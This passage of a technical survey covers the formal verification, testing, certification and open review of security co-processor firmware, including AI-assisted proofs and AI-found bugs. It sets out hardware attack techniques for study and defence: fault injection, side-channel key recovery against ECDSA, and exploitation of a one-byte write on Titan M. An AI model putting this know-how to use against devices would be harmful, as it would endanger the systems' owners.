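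Plain Ibex had already been tested extensively, and the researchers found only two bugs in it. One was a harmless decoding error. The other affected memory protection. After a certain type of instruction changed the protection settings, the processor could still check the next instruction against the old settings. The earlier testing had missed this bug, though the researchers do not consider it a significant vulnerability.

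The proofs leave out parts of both processors: multiplication and division, debug mode, memory bus errors, and optional instructions for manipulating individual bits, where another group found a bug. They also leave out timing, a more serious omission for a security processor. A separate project, VeriCHERI, found that an attacker could in principle learn a little about any word in CHERIoT-Ibex's memory by timing the processor's operations. The processor still computes the right results, so a proof about results cannot detect this leak.

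Larger processors are harder to verify. Ploix and colleagues note that engineers at Arm, working on much more complex designs, proved their properties only for a limited number of cycles and did not cover exceptions or memory management. The Ibex results also do not carry over to NVIDIA's RISC-V cores, because two processors can share an instruction set but have entirely different circuits, and so different bugs.

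### A whole device against a one-page description

A hardware security module (HSM) does little more than the discrete cryptographic module described earlier, so researchers have been able to verify small HSMs from the specification down to the signals on the wires. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) describes the verification of three such devices with a framework called Knox. The proofs cover hardware, software and timing leaks.

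Knox compares the specification directly with the finished circuit, which is too hard to do in one step for devices that use public-key cryptography. Its successor, Parfait, solves this problem by adding levels in between. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues go from the specification to a program in a language suited to proof, then to C, then to assembly code, and finally to the circuit. They prove at each step that the lower level reveals no more than the one above it, so the circuit reveals no more than the specification.

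One of their devices signs certificates. Its specification is about 40 lines long and has two commands, one to install the keys and one to sign a message. The implementation on an Ibex processor has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware description.

To define what it means for this device to leak nothing extra, the researchers use an imaginary *emulator*. The emulator may send commands to the specification and see the replies, but it never sees the keys. The device is secure if there is an emulator *E* such that, for every sequence of input signals *x*,

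Device(*x*) = *E*(*x*)

where both sides give the output signals in every clock cycle. If this holds, an attacker learns nothing from the device's wires beyond the permitted replies, because somebody without the keys could have produced the same signals. The definition also covers timing. If the device took longer with some keys than with others, the emulator would not know how long to wait, and the proof would fail. The timing leak in the TPM reference code is the kind of flaw that such a proof is designed to catch.

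Once the Parfait framework existed, new proofs took little human work. The researchers wrote and verified a second application, which hashes passwords, in two hours. Moving to another processor took two hours and ten lines of new proof. The researchers could not separate the work on the signing device from the work of building Parfait, so the total human effort for a first device remains unknown.

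Checking the signing device on Ibex took about 80 hours of computer time, because the checker worked through only 304 clock cycles a second. The real processor runs at 100 million cycles a second and produces a signature in about 0.9 seconds. The simpler password device took six minutes to check. A processor that runs for months and handles many kinds of request would need a different method, or a way to divide its work into short, independent commands.

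The verified device is also slow. It makes 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 12.5 and 13.7 for two commercial products, although the products use different processors. Much of the gap comes from CompCert, the verified compiler that Parfait uses. The same device makes 8.1 signatures a second with GCC, an ordinary compiler.

A customer would still have to trust the 40-line specification, about 100 lines describing how commands travel over the wires, and the proof tools, instead of nearly 16,000 lines of implementation. The researchers also changed Ibex's reset signals and multiplier before verifying it, so the proof does not apply to the unmodified core.

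The method suits a module that only signs attestation reports, but it is less suited to the GSP. A specification of the GSP's more than 1,500 command types would be far longer than 40 lines, so mistakes in it would be harder to spot.

### The cost of proofs before and after AI

For decades, the main obstacle was the human effort of writing proofs. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that, like NVIDIA's separation kernel, mainly isolates programs from one another. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts its verification, completed in 2009, at about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The CompCert compiler took about three person-years and 42,000 lines. The two projects therefore averaged about 10,000 and 14,000 lines of proof per person-year, respectively.

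Designers can reduce this work by simplifying the design before they write any proofs. IBM's ACE is an open-source security monitor that isolates virtual machines on RISC-V processors. In *ACE*, Ozga, Hunt and colleagues (2025) cite an expectation that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the specification. They therefore divided memory into protected and unprotected parts once, at start-up, and let the hypervisor create a protected virtual machine with a single request instead of a series. Even with these simplifications, they had proved only the memory safety of a core part of ACE, which is the first step toward proving its security.

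In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for *fuzzing*, which means testing a program with many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A fuzz test includes a small program that passes any input it is given to the library. The verification project turned these tests into specifications, and Claude proved that the small programs would finish normally on every permitted input, not only on those already tested.

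According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs came to about 180 million lines, or about 600,000 for each compiled program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions. Writing that much by hand at seL4's rate would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison exaggerates the gain, since a person would look for a shorter proof, but volunteer projects could not have managed even a hundredth of that effort. During the work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

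*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs is an especially good task for AI models because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof and makes the model try again. The model's mistakes waste computing time but do not produce a false result. This argument does not extend to the specifications, which the checker has to accept as given.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failures of assertions, the checks that a programmer writes into the code. They do not cover functions that the test programs never call, and a library that gives a wrong answer without crashing still passes. The seL4 team proved the much stronger result that its kernel behaves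 as a detailed specification requires. The October project came closer to that when Claude proved the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, correct against the format's published definition.

Other teams are also working directly on compiled programs. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof covering everything one Linux program does on an x86 processor. Engineers who prove compiled code correct do not have to trust the compiler, and they can use the same method for programs written in any language.

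These methods should make verifying a co-processor's firmware much less work. NVIDIA's control processors use RISC-V, the instruction set of the October proofs, but their firmware does not run as an ordinary Linux program. It changes hardware settings, responds to interrupts and shares memory with DMA engines, so engineers would first need an accurate model of that hardware. Only the vendor has the information to write one for a closed chip. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs get easier to produce, choosing the right specification, model and assumptions becomes the bottleneck.

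### An attack on proved firmware

In 2021, NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's products to find weaknesses, tested the value of the company's proofs. Moy (2021), in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link*, summarises the DEF CON talk that Zabrocki and Matrosov gave on this test. The target was NVIDIA firmware whose developers had used SPARK to prove the absence of run-time errors. Zabrocki translated the compiled firmware into a more readable form and, while studying it, discovered a vulnerability in the RISC-V instruction set itself. Matrosov then exploited the vulnerability by using fault injection on an NVIDIA chip.

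Moy, who works on SPARK at AdaCore, concludes that the proofs forced the attackers to look beyond the software. That is plausible, though a single exercise cannot establish that the firmware had no other flaws. The proof ruled out the easiest kind of attack, but it assumed that the instruction set was sound and the hardware undisturbed, and the attackers eventually succeeded by exploiting both assumptions together.

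Verifying the processor as Ploix and colleagues verified Ibex would not have solved the first problem. That method defines correct behaviour by the instruction set, so a circuit that follows an unsafe rule in the instruction set would still pass. Parfait depends less on the instruction set because it checks the firmware on the actual circuit, but it does not cover attackers who send anything other than ordinary digital signals.

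Firmware specifications can be wrong in the same way. Suppose an attestation routine's contract requires a valid signature on every report but does not require the fingerprints to come from the boot process. The routine could then sign false fingerprints supplied by an attacker and still satisfy its contract. Public descriptions of a proof can also make it sound broader than it is. The makers of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that RISC-V programs ran correctly, announced a project to verify all of its core components. After a bug came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong properties of only certain parts.

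It is easy to leave the host's changes to shared memory out of the model. Suppose firmware reads a message's length from shared memory, checks that it is at most 256, and then reads it again for the copy. The host may have changed it between the two reads. If the programmer has declared the length as an ordinary variable, the prover treats it as constant and accepts the code. The firmware should instead copy the length into private memory once, and check and use only that copy. Moy notes that GNATprove also does not detect when a program runs out of memory, and that engineers need a separate tool to find some of these cases.

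Physical faults undermine a proof more directly. Engineers might prove that a boot ROM never starts firmware with an invalid signature, but the proof assumes that the processor carries out every instruction. The voltage attack on AMD's Secure Processor broke that assumption. A common defence is to check the signature twice, so that an attacker has to cause two well-timed faults. An ordinary proof can't show the benefit of this, because in a model without faults the second check always passes if the first did. A compiler might remove it as unnecessary. Ozga and colleagues exclude physical attacks from ACE's guarantees and leave the defence to hardware, such as two processors that run the same instructions and compare their results.

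A proof can exclude a side channel only if the model includes it. Parfait covers timing because its specification fixes the output signals in every clock cycle. It does not cover power use, temperature or radio emissions, which depend on the physical chip as well as its logical design. Engineers have to measure real hardware to find those leaks.

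## Testing the firmware

Tests can reveal mistakes hidden by a proof's assumptions because they run the firmware itself, often on the real chip. But a security co-processor is unusually hard to test, because its designers stop outsiders from reading its memory or pausing its program. A tester who sends a bad command may get back only an error code, which doesn't show whether the firmware rejected the command cleanly or damaged its own memory first. *Attack on Titan M, Reloaded*, Melotti's talk about a Google phone security chip, describes working with almost no debugging support and often with only these codes.

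The firmware is also hard to run anywhere but on its own chip. It needs particular fuses, timers and encryption circuits, and without them it may stop or wait for ever. Before manufacture, engineers can simulate the whole chip and see every signal, but the simulation runs far more slowly than the chip will. After manufacture, tests run at full speed but reveal little of what happens inside the chip, as Islam, Tabassum and colleagues note in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*.

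### From unit tests to red teams

Suppose a programmer writing the routine from the previous section, which copies a host's message into a 256-byte buffer, forgets to check the message's length.

A *unit test* calls one routine with inputs the developer chose and compares the result with the expected answer. Tests with messages of 0, 10 and 256 bytes would all pass. A 257-byte message would expose the mistake, but only if the developer thought to try it and the test detects the extra byte. *Simulation tests* cover larger parts of the system. The firmware runs on a simulated circuit, and engineers compare the circuit's signals with the expected ones. This can catch errors in how the firmware and circuit interact, such as firmware that uses a key before the circuit has finished loading it. Because simulation is slow, it tends to miss flaws that appear only after hours of operation.

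An *emulator* is a program that imitates the chip's processor, so the compiled firmware can run on an ordinary computer. The tester supplies the firmware and the messages a host might send, and can watch every instruction and memory access. Few emulators also imitate the rest of the chip, so testers usually replace the functions that need the missing hardware with simple substitutes. They cannot find flaws in the functions they replaced.

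Testers *fuzz* the command interface by sending it generated messages and watching for crashes, strange return codes and, in an emulator, forbidden memory accesses. Purely random messages rarely get past the firmware's first checks. If the firmware requires a particular 32-bit value at the start, only about one random message in 4.3 billion will have it. Testers therefore often give the fuzzer a description of the message format. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which code each message reaches and varies the messages that reach new code. Such a fuzzer would probably hit the missing length check within minutes, but it would not detect firmware that signs a false report without crashing.

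Fuzzers also have trouble finding flaws that take several commands in the right order to trigger. The GSP's 1,588 known command types can form about 4 billion sequences of three, even if every parameter stays the same. At 1,000 sequences a second, trying each once would take 46 days.

In *tests with injected faults*, engineers give the chip an input it should reject, such as a firmware image with a bad signature, and disturb the chip during the check. On real hardware they vary the voltage or the clock. In a simulator they can skip an instruction or flip a bit. They watch for anything the firmware should never do, such as starting the image with the bad signature. If the check takes 10,000 instructions, skipping each in turn takes 10,000 tests. If the firmware checks the signature twice, testers have to skip pairs of instructions, and there are about 50 million pairs. The tests also cover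 only the kinds of fault that engineers know about. Islam and colleagues note that SoFI, a tool that looks for fault-injection weaknesses in a design, may misjudge an entirely new method of attack.

*Side-channel measurement* looks for leaks rather than wrong results. The tester makes the chip repeat an operation with two groups of inputs, for example one fixed and one random, and records the time, power use or electromagnetic emissions. If the averages of the two groups differ by more than noise can explain, the recordings reveal something about the input. A common measure is

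*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) ÷ √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m* is a group's average, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of recordings in it. Testers often treat a value above 4.5, in either direction, as a leak. Suppose that the standard deviation is 10 units in both groups and the true difference is 0.5. With 1,000 recordings in each group, *t* would typically be about 1.1 and the chip would pass. With 20,000 it would be about 5 and the same chip would fail. A pass therefore means little without the number of recordings, and it covers only the operations that the tester recorded.

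An *internal red team* can use all of these methods. The vendor gives the team source code, documents and chips with debugging enabled, and it tries to reach a goal such as reading a key. It can also combine weaknesses that separate tests would miss, as NVIDIA's team did when it used fault injection to exploit a gap in the RISC-V instruction set. But the results depend on who is on the team and how much time they have. Islam and colleagues say that penetration testing is limited by its heavy reliance on human expertise, particularly against new threats.

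### Quarkslab's study of Titan M

Google introduced the Titan M in 2018 as a separate security chip for its Pixel phones. It helps with secure boot and protects keys for Android apps through a feature called StrongBox. *Attacking Titan M with Only One Byte* (Melotti, Rossi Bellom and Teuwen, 2022) describes how three researchers at the security company Quarkslab tested the Titan M's firmware without the source code, as part of a year and a half of work on the chip.

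The researchers considered the design good in several ways. The operating system is small, with a fixed set of tasks, and it never allocates memory while running, which rules out a family of memory errors. No region of memory is both writable and executable. But the chip had few other defences against memory corruption, so they used fuzzers to look for it.

The researchers first did black-box testing on the real chip, sending it messages and observing only its replies. They took the message formats from Android's public source code. Then they ran the firmware, which Google makes available, in an emulator and tested three of its tasks separately with a coverage-guided fuzzer.

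| | Black-box tests on the chip | Fuzzing in the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| What they could observe | Return codes and crashes | Each instruction and memory access |
| Known bugs found again | Several, on older firmware | All but one |
| New flaws | One minor error, behind two crashes | A serious out-of-bounds write |
| Main gaps | Code that simple messages do not reach | Functions that need the chip's hardware |

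The black-box crashes all came within a few minutes, so the researchers suspected that they were finding only shallow bugs. The emulator let them test the firmware more deeply, but it raised an error only if the firmware touched memory that should not exist. It would miss a write that landed slightly past its buffer, in memory the firmware was allowed to use. The researchers added their own checks for some of these cases, but each check took time to design and slowed the fuzzer.

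The serious flaw, CVE-2022-20233, was in the code that imports keys. The firmware used a number from the message as a position in a buffer without checking it properly, so an attacker could write outside the buffer. They could write only a single byte, always with the value 1, and only at certain positions. The chip's memory layout never changes, which removes one family of errors but made this one much easier to exploit, because the researchers could work out in advance which byte was worth changing. They used a bug that a reviewer might well have rated harmless to run their own sequence of the chip's existing code and read almost any of its memory.

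The attack exposed the chip's secrets, its boot ROM, and the StrongBox keys of any app whose encrypted key file the attacker could read. It required either full control of the phone's operating system or physical access to the connection between the two chips. Keys that an app had tied to the user's password stayed safe because the phone encrypts them a second time.

Google shipped the vulnerable firmware in May 2022 and fixed it in June. This quick fix depended on outsiders who could obtain and run the firmware. If a vendor distributes its firmware only in encrypted form, outside testers can use only the black-box method, which found one minor error on Titan M.

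### OpenTitan's test coverage

OpenTitan, an open-source root of trust, publishes test results that makers of closed chips normally keep private. Most of these results concern the circuit rather than the firmware, but the same measures apply to both. Engineers run a large set of tests every night, and OpenTitan's *Available Data* lists the number of tests, the pass rate and four kinds of coverage for each block of the chip.

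| Coverage | What 100% means | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Tests ran every line of the design | A necessary check that nobody wrote |
| Toggle | Every tracked signal switched between low and high | A failure that needs a certain combination of signals |
| Assertion | Tests exercised every rule the engineers wrote down | A rule that is missing or mistaken |
| Functional | Tests exercised every scenario in the plan | A scenario that nobody planned |

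Firmware tests can reach 100% code coverage and still miss a bug. In the routine that lacks a length check, one ten-byte message runs every line, yet the overflow remains. Coverage tools measure which existing lines a test ran, so they cannot detect that the check is missing.

OpenTitan also publishes the test plans and the stage each block has reached. Engineers write the plan at stage V0 and carry it out during V1. The planned tests are complete at V2. A separate stage, V2S, then covers the block's security countermeasures, and V3 means that verification is complete. The plan for the whole chip includes what OpenTitan describes as a check for leaks of secure data into insecure locations. A technical committee reviews each block before it is final, and OpenTitan's rules require every code coverage item to be "completed or waived". A waiver can be sensible, such as for code that cannot run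 in a particular configuration, but readers have to look at the waivers to know what "complete" means. Only OpenTitan's members can see details of individual failures.

A more direct way to judge a set of tests is to insert errors into the design and count how many the tests catch. In slides on how the chipmaker Infineon approves its designs, Blackmore (2020) lists this alongside review as a way to qualify the test environment. If the tests catch 90 of 100 inserted errors, engineers can study the ten that were missed and write better tests. The result depends on how closely the inserted errors resemble real ones. Most inserted errors change what the chip calculates, unlike Infineon's best-known recent flaw.

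### Certification and EUCLEAK

Buyers who cannot test a chip themselves often rely on a certificate. *FIPS 140-3* is the US and Canadian governments' standard for cryptographic modules. An accredited laboratory checks that the module meets a list of requirements, such as running approved algorithms correctly and testing itself at start-up. The standard has four levels, and the higher ones require more protection against tampering. *Common Criteria* is an international scheme in which the maker states what the product protects and against whom. An independent laboratory then examines the design and tries to attack it, at a level of effort from 1 to 5. Laboratories experienced in evaluating smart cards do the most demanding work.

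*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports a side channel in the cryptographic library used in Infineon's security chips. Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

The leak was in ECDSA, a widely used signature method. To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number *k* and calculates

*s* = *k*⁻¹ (*h* + *r d*) mod *N*

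Here *d* is the private key, *h* is a fingerprint of the message, *N* is a public constant, and *r* and *s* form the signature. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows everything in this equation except *k* and *d*, so anyone who also learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key.

Infineon's library used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions with remainders, to find *k*⁻¹, the number that gives 1 modulo *N* when multiplied by *k*. The number of divisions depends on *k*. With *N* = 97, inverting 32 takes two divisions and inverting 35 takes six. Infineon's code did not hide such differences well enough, and Roche could observe them in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The code still produced correct results, as did the TPM code with the timing flaw.

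Roche worked out the method on a smart card that he could program, then demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. The attacker needs the device for a few minutes, along with expensive equipment and considerable skill. The later calculation took about 24 hours, which he believes more engineering could cut to less than one hour. He found the same leak in two newer Infineon products, including a TPM of the kind that many servers use during secure boot. Swissbit, which makes another login device, rated the flaw at only 4.9 out of 10 in its *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) because the attack is so demanding. Although that rating suits a personal login device, it would be too low for a security co-processor whose owner is the suspected attacker.

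If each of the eighty evaluations had independently had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, the probability that all of them would miss it would have been 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. For independent evaluations to have a 50% chance of all missing it, each one's chance of finding it must have been below 1%. The evaluations may have been that unlikely to find this kind of leak, but more plausibly they were not independent. Laboratories evaluating a familiar library have good reason to concentrate on what is new, and they share many of the same ideas about where leaks occur. Roche believes his was the first demonstration of a side-channel attack on an implementation of this version of the algorithm.

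Certification can still remove many weaknesses. It forces the maker to write down its claims, and a skilled laboratory will find most of the attacks that are already known. But a certificate applies to a particular version, which complicates later fixes. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's federal cybersecurity office had to recertify some products after the EUCLEAK attack because they met the criteria only with updated software. A vendor that fixes a flaw quickly may have to choose between the certified firmware and the fixed version until the fix is certified.

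### AI and the EDK II flaw

In 2026, AI models found a serious flaw in EDK II, the open-source project that most hardware makers use to build UEFI firmware, which runs first on a server's main processor. Earlier reviewers had missed the flaw for longer than the EUCLEAK leak went unnoticed. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is a buffer overflow in the network-boot driver, caused by a miscalculated length. An attacker on the same network could use it to run code before the operating system loads, but only while the machine is booting over the network. In a Google laboratory test, a machine with Secure Boot switched on started an unsigned operating system. The project rated the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

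The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) dates the faulty calculation to April 2008. According to Anthropic, as summarised in Faisal's *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (2026), maintainers had since revised the code four times, and security auditors and fuzzing projects had examined it. Quarkslab had already reported nine other flaws in the same networking package, which the CERT Coordination Center lists in *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024). Nobody had been responsible for maintaining the package since mid-2023.

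Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a series of automated reviews based on its Gemini models. Before an engineer looks at the result, the system compares possible findings, removes duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach the code. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September. It worked from the source code alone, without a crash to show where the flaw was. It also wrote a fix and tests for the fix, which Anthropic's researchers checked.

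Reading code in this way avoids some of the limits of fuzzing. A fuzzer has to run a working copy of the firmware and produce the input that triggers a flaw, while a model can find a calculation that is wrong for unusually large messages without running anything. This suits firmware that is hard to run without its chip. However, finding one flaw does not show how many others the models missed, and source code does not directly show power use or electromagnetic leaks.

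Repairing servers took much longer than writing the fix. The project added the fix to its code on 15 October and published its advisory a week later. HPE's corrected firmware is dated 11 to 13 November, about six months after Google discovered the flaw. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reports that Supermicro was still releasing fixes model by model at the start of December, with many older boards covered only on request. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, and ThreatRoundup reports that the company estimates six to twelve months or more for critical flaws of this type. Each manufacturer has to build and test its own version, and operators then have to restart servers they would rather keep running.

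Attackers can use that interval. ThreatRoundup found reports of public exploit code for the flaw in three places on GitHub, but knew of no real attacks. Attackers with similar models could also find such flaws before any fix exists. Two companies independently found this one about four months apart, so a third party might have found it too. According to ThreatRoundup, the project's maintainers now argue that keeping such discoveries secret achieves little when someone else's AI can easily repeat them.

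EDK II runs on the host, so this flaw would give an attacker control of the server rather than of the GPU's security co-processors. The same kind of review should work on co-processor firmware. Vendors have an advantage there because they can give a model the source code, while outsiders usually have only the compiled program or nothing. That advantage is temporary, because a later, better model may find what today's reviewers missed. Vendors therefore have most to gain from reviewing the boot ROM this way before manufacture.

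## Open designs and outside review

A vendor can prove its firmware correct, test it and use AI models to review it, but outsiders can do much less without the source code. What a vendor discloses therefore affects who can look for flaws and how much a buyer has to trust the vendor's claims.

### Four degrees of openness

At minimum, a vendor can publish documents that describe the design. It can also show its source code to a few chosen reviewers, publish the firmware's source code, or publish the hardware design as well.

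| What the vendor discloses | What other outsiders can check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the described design makes sense | NVIDIA's FSP, GSP and SEC2 |
| Source code, to chosen reviewers | The reviewers' report, if they publish one | AMD's Secure Processor in 2022 |
| Firmware source, to everyone | The program, but not the circuit that runs it | Part of AMD's Secure Processor firmware since 2023 |
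| Hardware design and firmware, to everyone | Both, except for parts specific to the factory or supplier | OpenTitan and Caliptra |

NVIDIA publishes its driver's source code but keeps the firmware closed, and ABI Research, an analyst firm, describes the root of trust in each family of NVIDIA chips as proprietary. Yet NVIDIA and AMD are both founders of Caliptra, an open root of trust. ABI Research thinks the two companies want to offer their cloud customers both open and proprietary options.

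### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is a design for a complete security chip. Google developed it with partners over seven years, and the non-profit company lowRISC maintains it. In March 2026, Google announced that Chromebook laptops with the first commercial OpenTitan chip, made by Nuvoton, were on sale (*OpenTitan shipping in production*, 2026). Google expected to deploy the chip in its data centres later that year. More than 275 people have contributed to the code. Anyone can review the design, buy a chip from a supplier or have one manufactured. A second version, Darjeeling, is meant to be built into a larger chip. According to OpenTitan, the processor company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had sent a chip design that includes Darjeeling to be manufactured.

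Caliptra was designed from the start as a block inside a larger data-centre chip, such as a CPU or GPU. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded it in 2022 at the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware organisation, now hosts the code. Anyone can attend the meetings, use the design or contribute to it after signing a licence agreement. But the four founders make up the technical committee, and CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) says that major technical issues need a three-quarters vote. Any three founders can therefore decide such an issue, and governments and smaller buyers can only try to persuade them.

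The Caliptra project publishes its specification, circuit description, boot ROM, firmware, tests and test coverage reports. The firmware is in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, puts the full design at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in cryptographic hardware. Few people have time to read all the published material. The circuit description alone runs to more than 300,000 lines, according to the verification company Caspia Technologies (2026). That is over 20 times as long as the hardware description of the signing device that the Parfait researchers verified.

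#### What stays closed

Both projects publish the circuit in a hardware description language, which specifies what the logic does but not where each transistor goes. To make a chip, a company has to turn this description into a physical layout using the factory's library of standard cells. Factories usually share these libraries only under confidentiality agreements, so the company cannot publish the finished layout.

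Open designs leave out some parts, which come from specialist suppliers. CHIPS Alliance's diagrams put Caliptra's memory, fuses and noise source in a wrapper around the open core, and the company that builds the chip has to supply them. OpenTitan's public code has simulation models in place of the real analogue circuits and flash memory. Such gaps are common even in chips for unusually cautious buyers. In *Baochip-1x*, Posch (2026) calls one new chip for high-assurance uses "mostly-open".

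The noise source deserves the most suspicion because it produces the random numbers the chip uses to make keys. If a supplier built in a hidden pattern, anyone who knew the pattern could guess the keys, even if every published part worked as described.

#### Which accelerators use Caliptra

Public accounts of Caliptra do not identify any AI accelerator, shipping or announced, that contains it. In December 2025, ABI Research wrote that none of the vendors it discussed had announced a product line, and that it expected progress to speed up in 2026. CHIPS Alliance reports "widespread adoption" in cloud processors, memory and storage devices, without naming products. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into a server control chip, but that chip manages the server rather than running AI models.

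Some accelerators may contain Caliptra without their makers having said so, but until a maker names a product, buyers cannot choose an accelerator for its open root of trust. Caliptra is still in active development. In August, CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks by engineers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA for an October conference, including one on broader testing for the next version, Caliptra 2.2.

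### Google's review of AMD's Secure Processor

Google's review of the AMD Secure Processor shows what outsiders can achieve when a vendor gives them private access. Google sells confidential virtual machines that run on AMD's EPYC processors, so it had its own reasons to check AMD's claims. The review took several months. *Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023) dates its start to 2021, and Google published the report in May 2022.

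AMD gave the team the processor's source code, production chips and help from its engineers. The reviewers concentrated on the firmware for Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), AMD's technology for encrypting the memory of virtual machines. They were most interested in its newest version, SEV-SNP, which is supposed to protect a customer even from a hostile hypervisor. SEV-SNP relies on a table that records which virtual machine, if any, owns each page of memory.

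The team found 19 issues, which AMD fixed, according to Forshaw (2022). They ranged from misused cryptography to memory corruption. Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues (2022), in *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review*, describe several together with AMD's repairs:

| Flaw | Possible effect | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The firmware checked who owned a page too long before writing to it | Overwriting a customer's memory | The firmware must hold the page itself before it writes |
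| The firmware misjudged a page in an unusual state | Overwriting protected pages | A rewritten check that covers every state |
| The firmware treated a device's addresses as ordinary memory | Switching on debugging for a protected virtual machine | A check that every address is in real memory |
| A cache kept old ownership records after start-up | Changing the ownership table from an attached device | Keeping the table read-only for devices |

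The last fix works around the hardware, because the Secure Processor cannot clear that cache. The second flaw would have been hard to find by examining one component at a time, since each behaved reasonably on its own. The reviewers looked for such cases by writing down rules that must always hold, such as "no two virtual machines share an encryption key", and searching for exceptions.

Access to the source code also improved the Google team's tests. The team replaced the calls to AMD's cryptographic hardware with substitutes and compiled the firmware for an ordinary computer, where a tool could detect any access outside a buffer. They then ran Wycheproof, a public collection of difficult test cases for cryptographic code, and found that a signature check in the privileged bootloader wrote 24 bytes past the end of its buffer. The team also wrote a fuzzer for the SEV commands. It mostly found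 shallow problems that the team already knew about, plus one new flaw that could leave two virtual machines with the same key.

Another flaw shows how a security co-processor can add to the attack surface by giving an attacker a route that would not otherwise exist. The firmware checked a caller's privileges too late, so an attacker who controlled the operating system could get the Secure Processor to corrupt memory belonging to more privileged firmware on the main processor.

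Cohen and colleagues concluded that the SEV-SNP firmware "meets a high security bar". Their review excluded physical attacks and the repeated ciphertexts produced by AMD's memory encryption, which the TEE.fail researchers exploited in 2025.

Researchers also kept finding flaws within the scope of the review. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* reports that a team at ETH Zurich broke SEV-SNP's integrity protection in 2025 by exploiting an error in how the Secure Processor sets up the ownership table. Google's reviewers had already found a different error in the same step. Tom's Hardware describes another attack, presented at a 2026 conference, that needs no physical access and worked every time in the researchers' tests. A review by skilled people with full access can remove many flaws, but it is poor evidence that none remain.

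A review of Intel's Trust Domain Extensions, a similar technology, started earlier in the product's life. Google Project Zero (2023) reports 10 confirmed vulnerabilities in source code that Intel had not yet released. Intel fixed the software bugs before the public launch.

### Public firmware and shared reviews

According to Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen's *Security through collaboration*, AMD was already "working toward a model of open source security firmware" when Google published its report. In August 2023, AMD published the source code of its SEV firmware so that customers could examine it themselves (AMD, 2023).

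AMD's release of the SEV firmware code has limits. The licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) Firmware License*, applies to the firmware for fourth-generation EPYC processors, while Google had reviewed the third generation. AMD offers the code for assessment and does not accept contributions. SEV is also only one of the programs on the Secure Processor, which starts from a boot ROM and a separate bootloader, so a reader who finds no flaws in the SEV code still has to trust both.

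Many cloud companies hired experts to audit the firmware in the devices they bought, but Microsoft notes that usually only the company that arranged an audit gained assurance from it. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project (OCP) introduced the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or SAFE. An approved laboratory examines the vendor's firmware by a common method and issues a short report that other buyers can use. *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* lists GPUs and other accelerators among the devices the programme is meant to cover.

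A SAFE review has no pass mark. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that it assures buyers only that a review followed a standard approach. Vendors therefore have less reason to push the laboratory for an easy certificate, but buyers have to read the report and judge how serious the findings are. NCC Group, an approved laboratory, has audited Caliptra's boot ROM and firmware under the programme.

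SAFE suits a vendor that wants to keep its source code secret but can accept a visit from a laboratory. A government that distrusts the vendor may also distrust the laboratory, and the report alone cannot resolve that distrust.

### The case for and against openness

#### Checking for backdoors

Buyers who distrust a vendor have the most to gain from an open design. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips have any. Because the firmware was closed, neither side could easily settle the matter. If NVIDIA had used a published root of trust, Chinese engineers could at least have searched that part of the design themselves.

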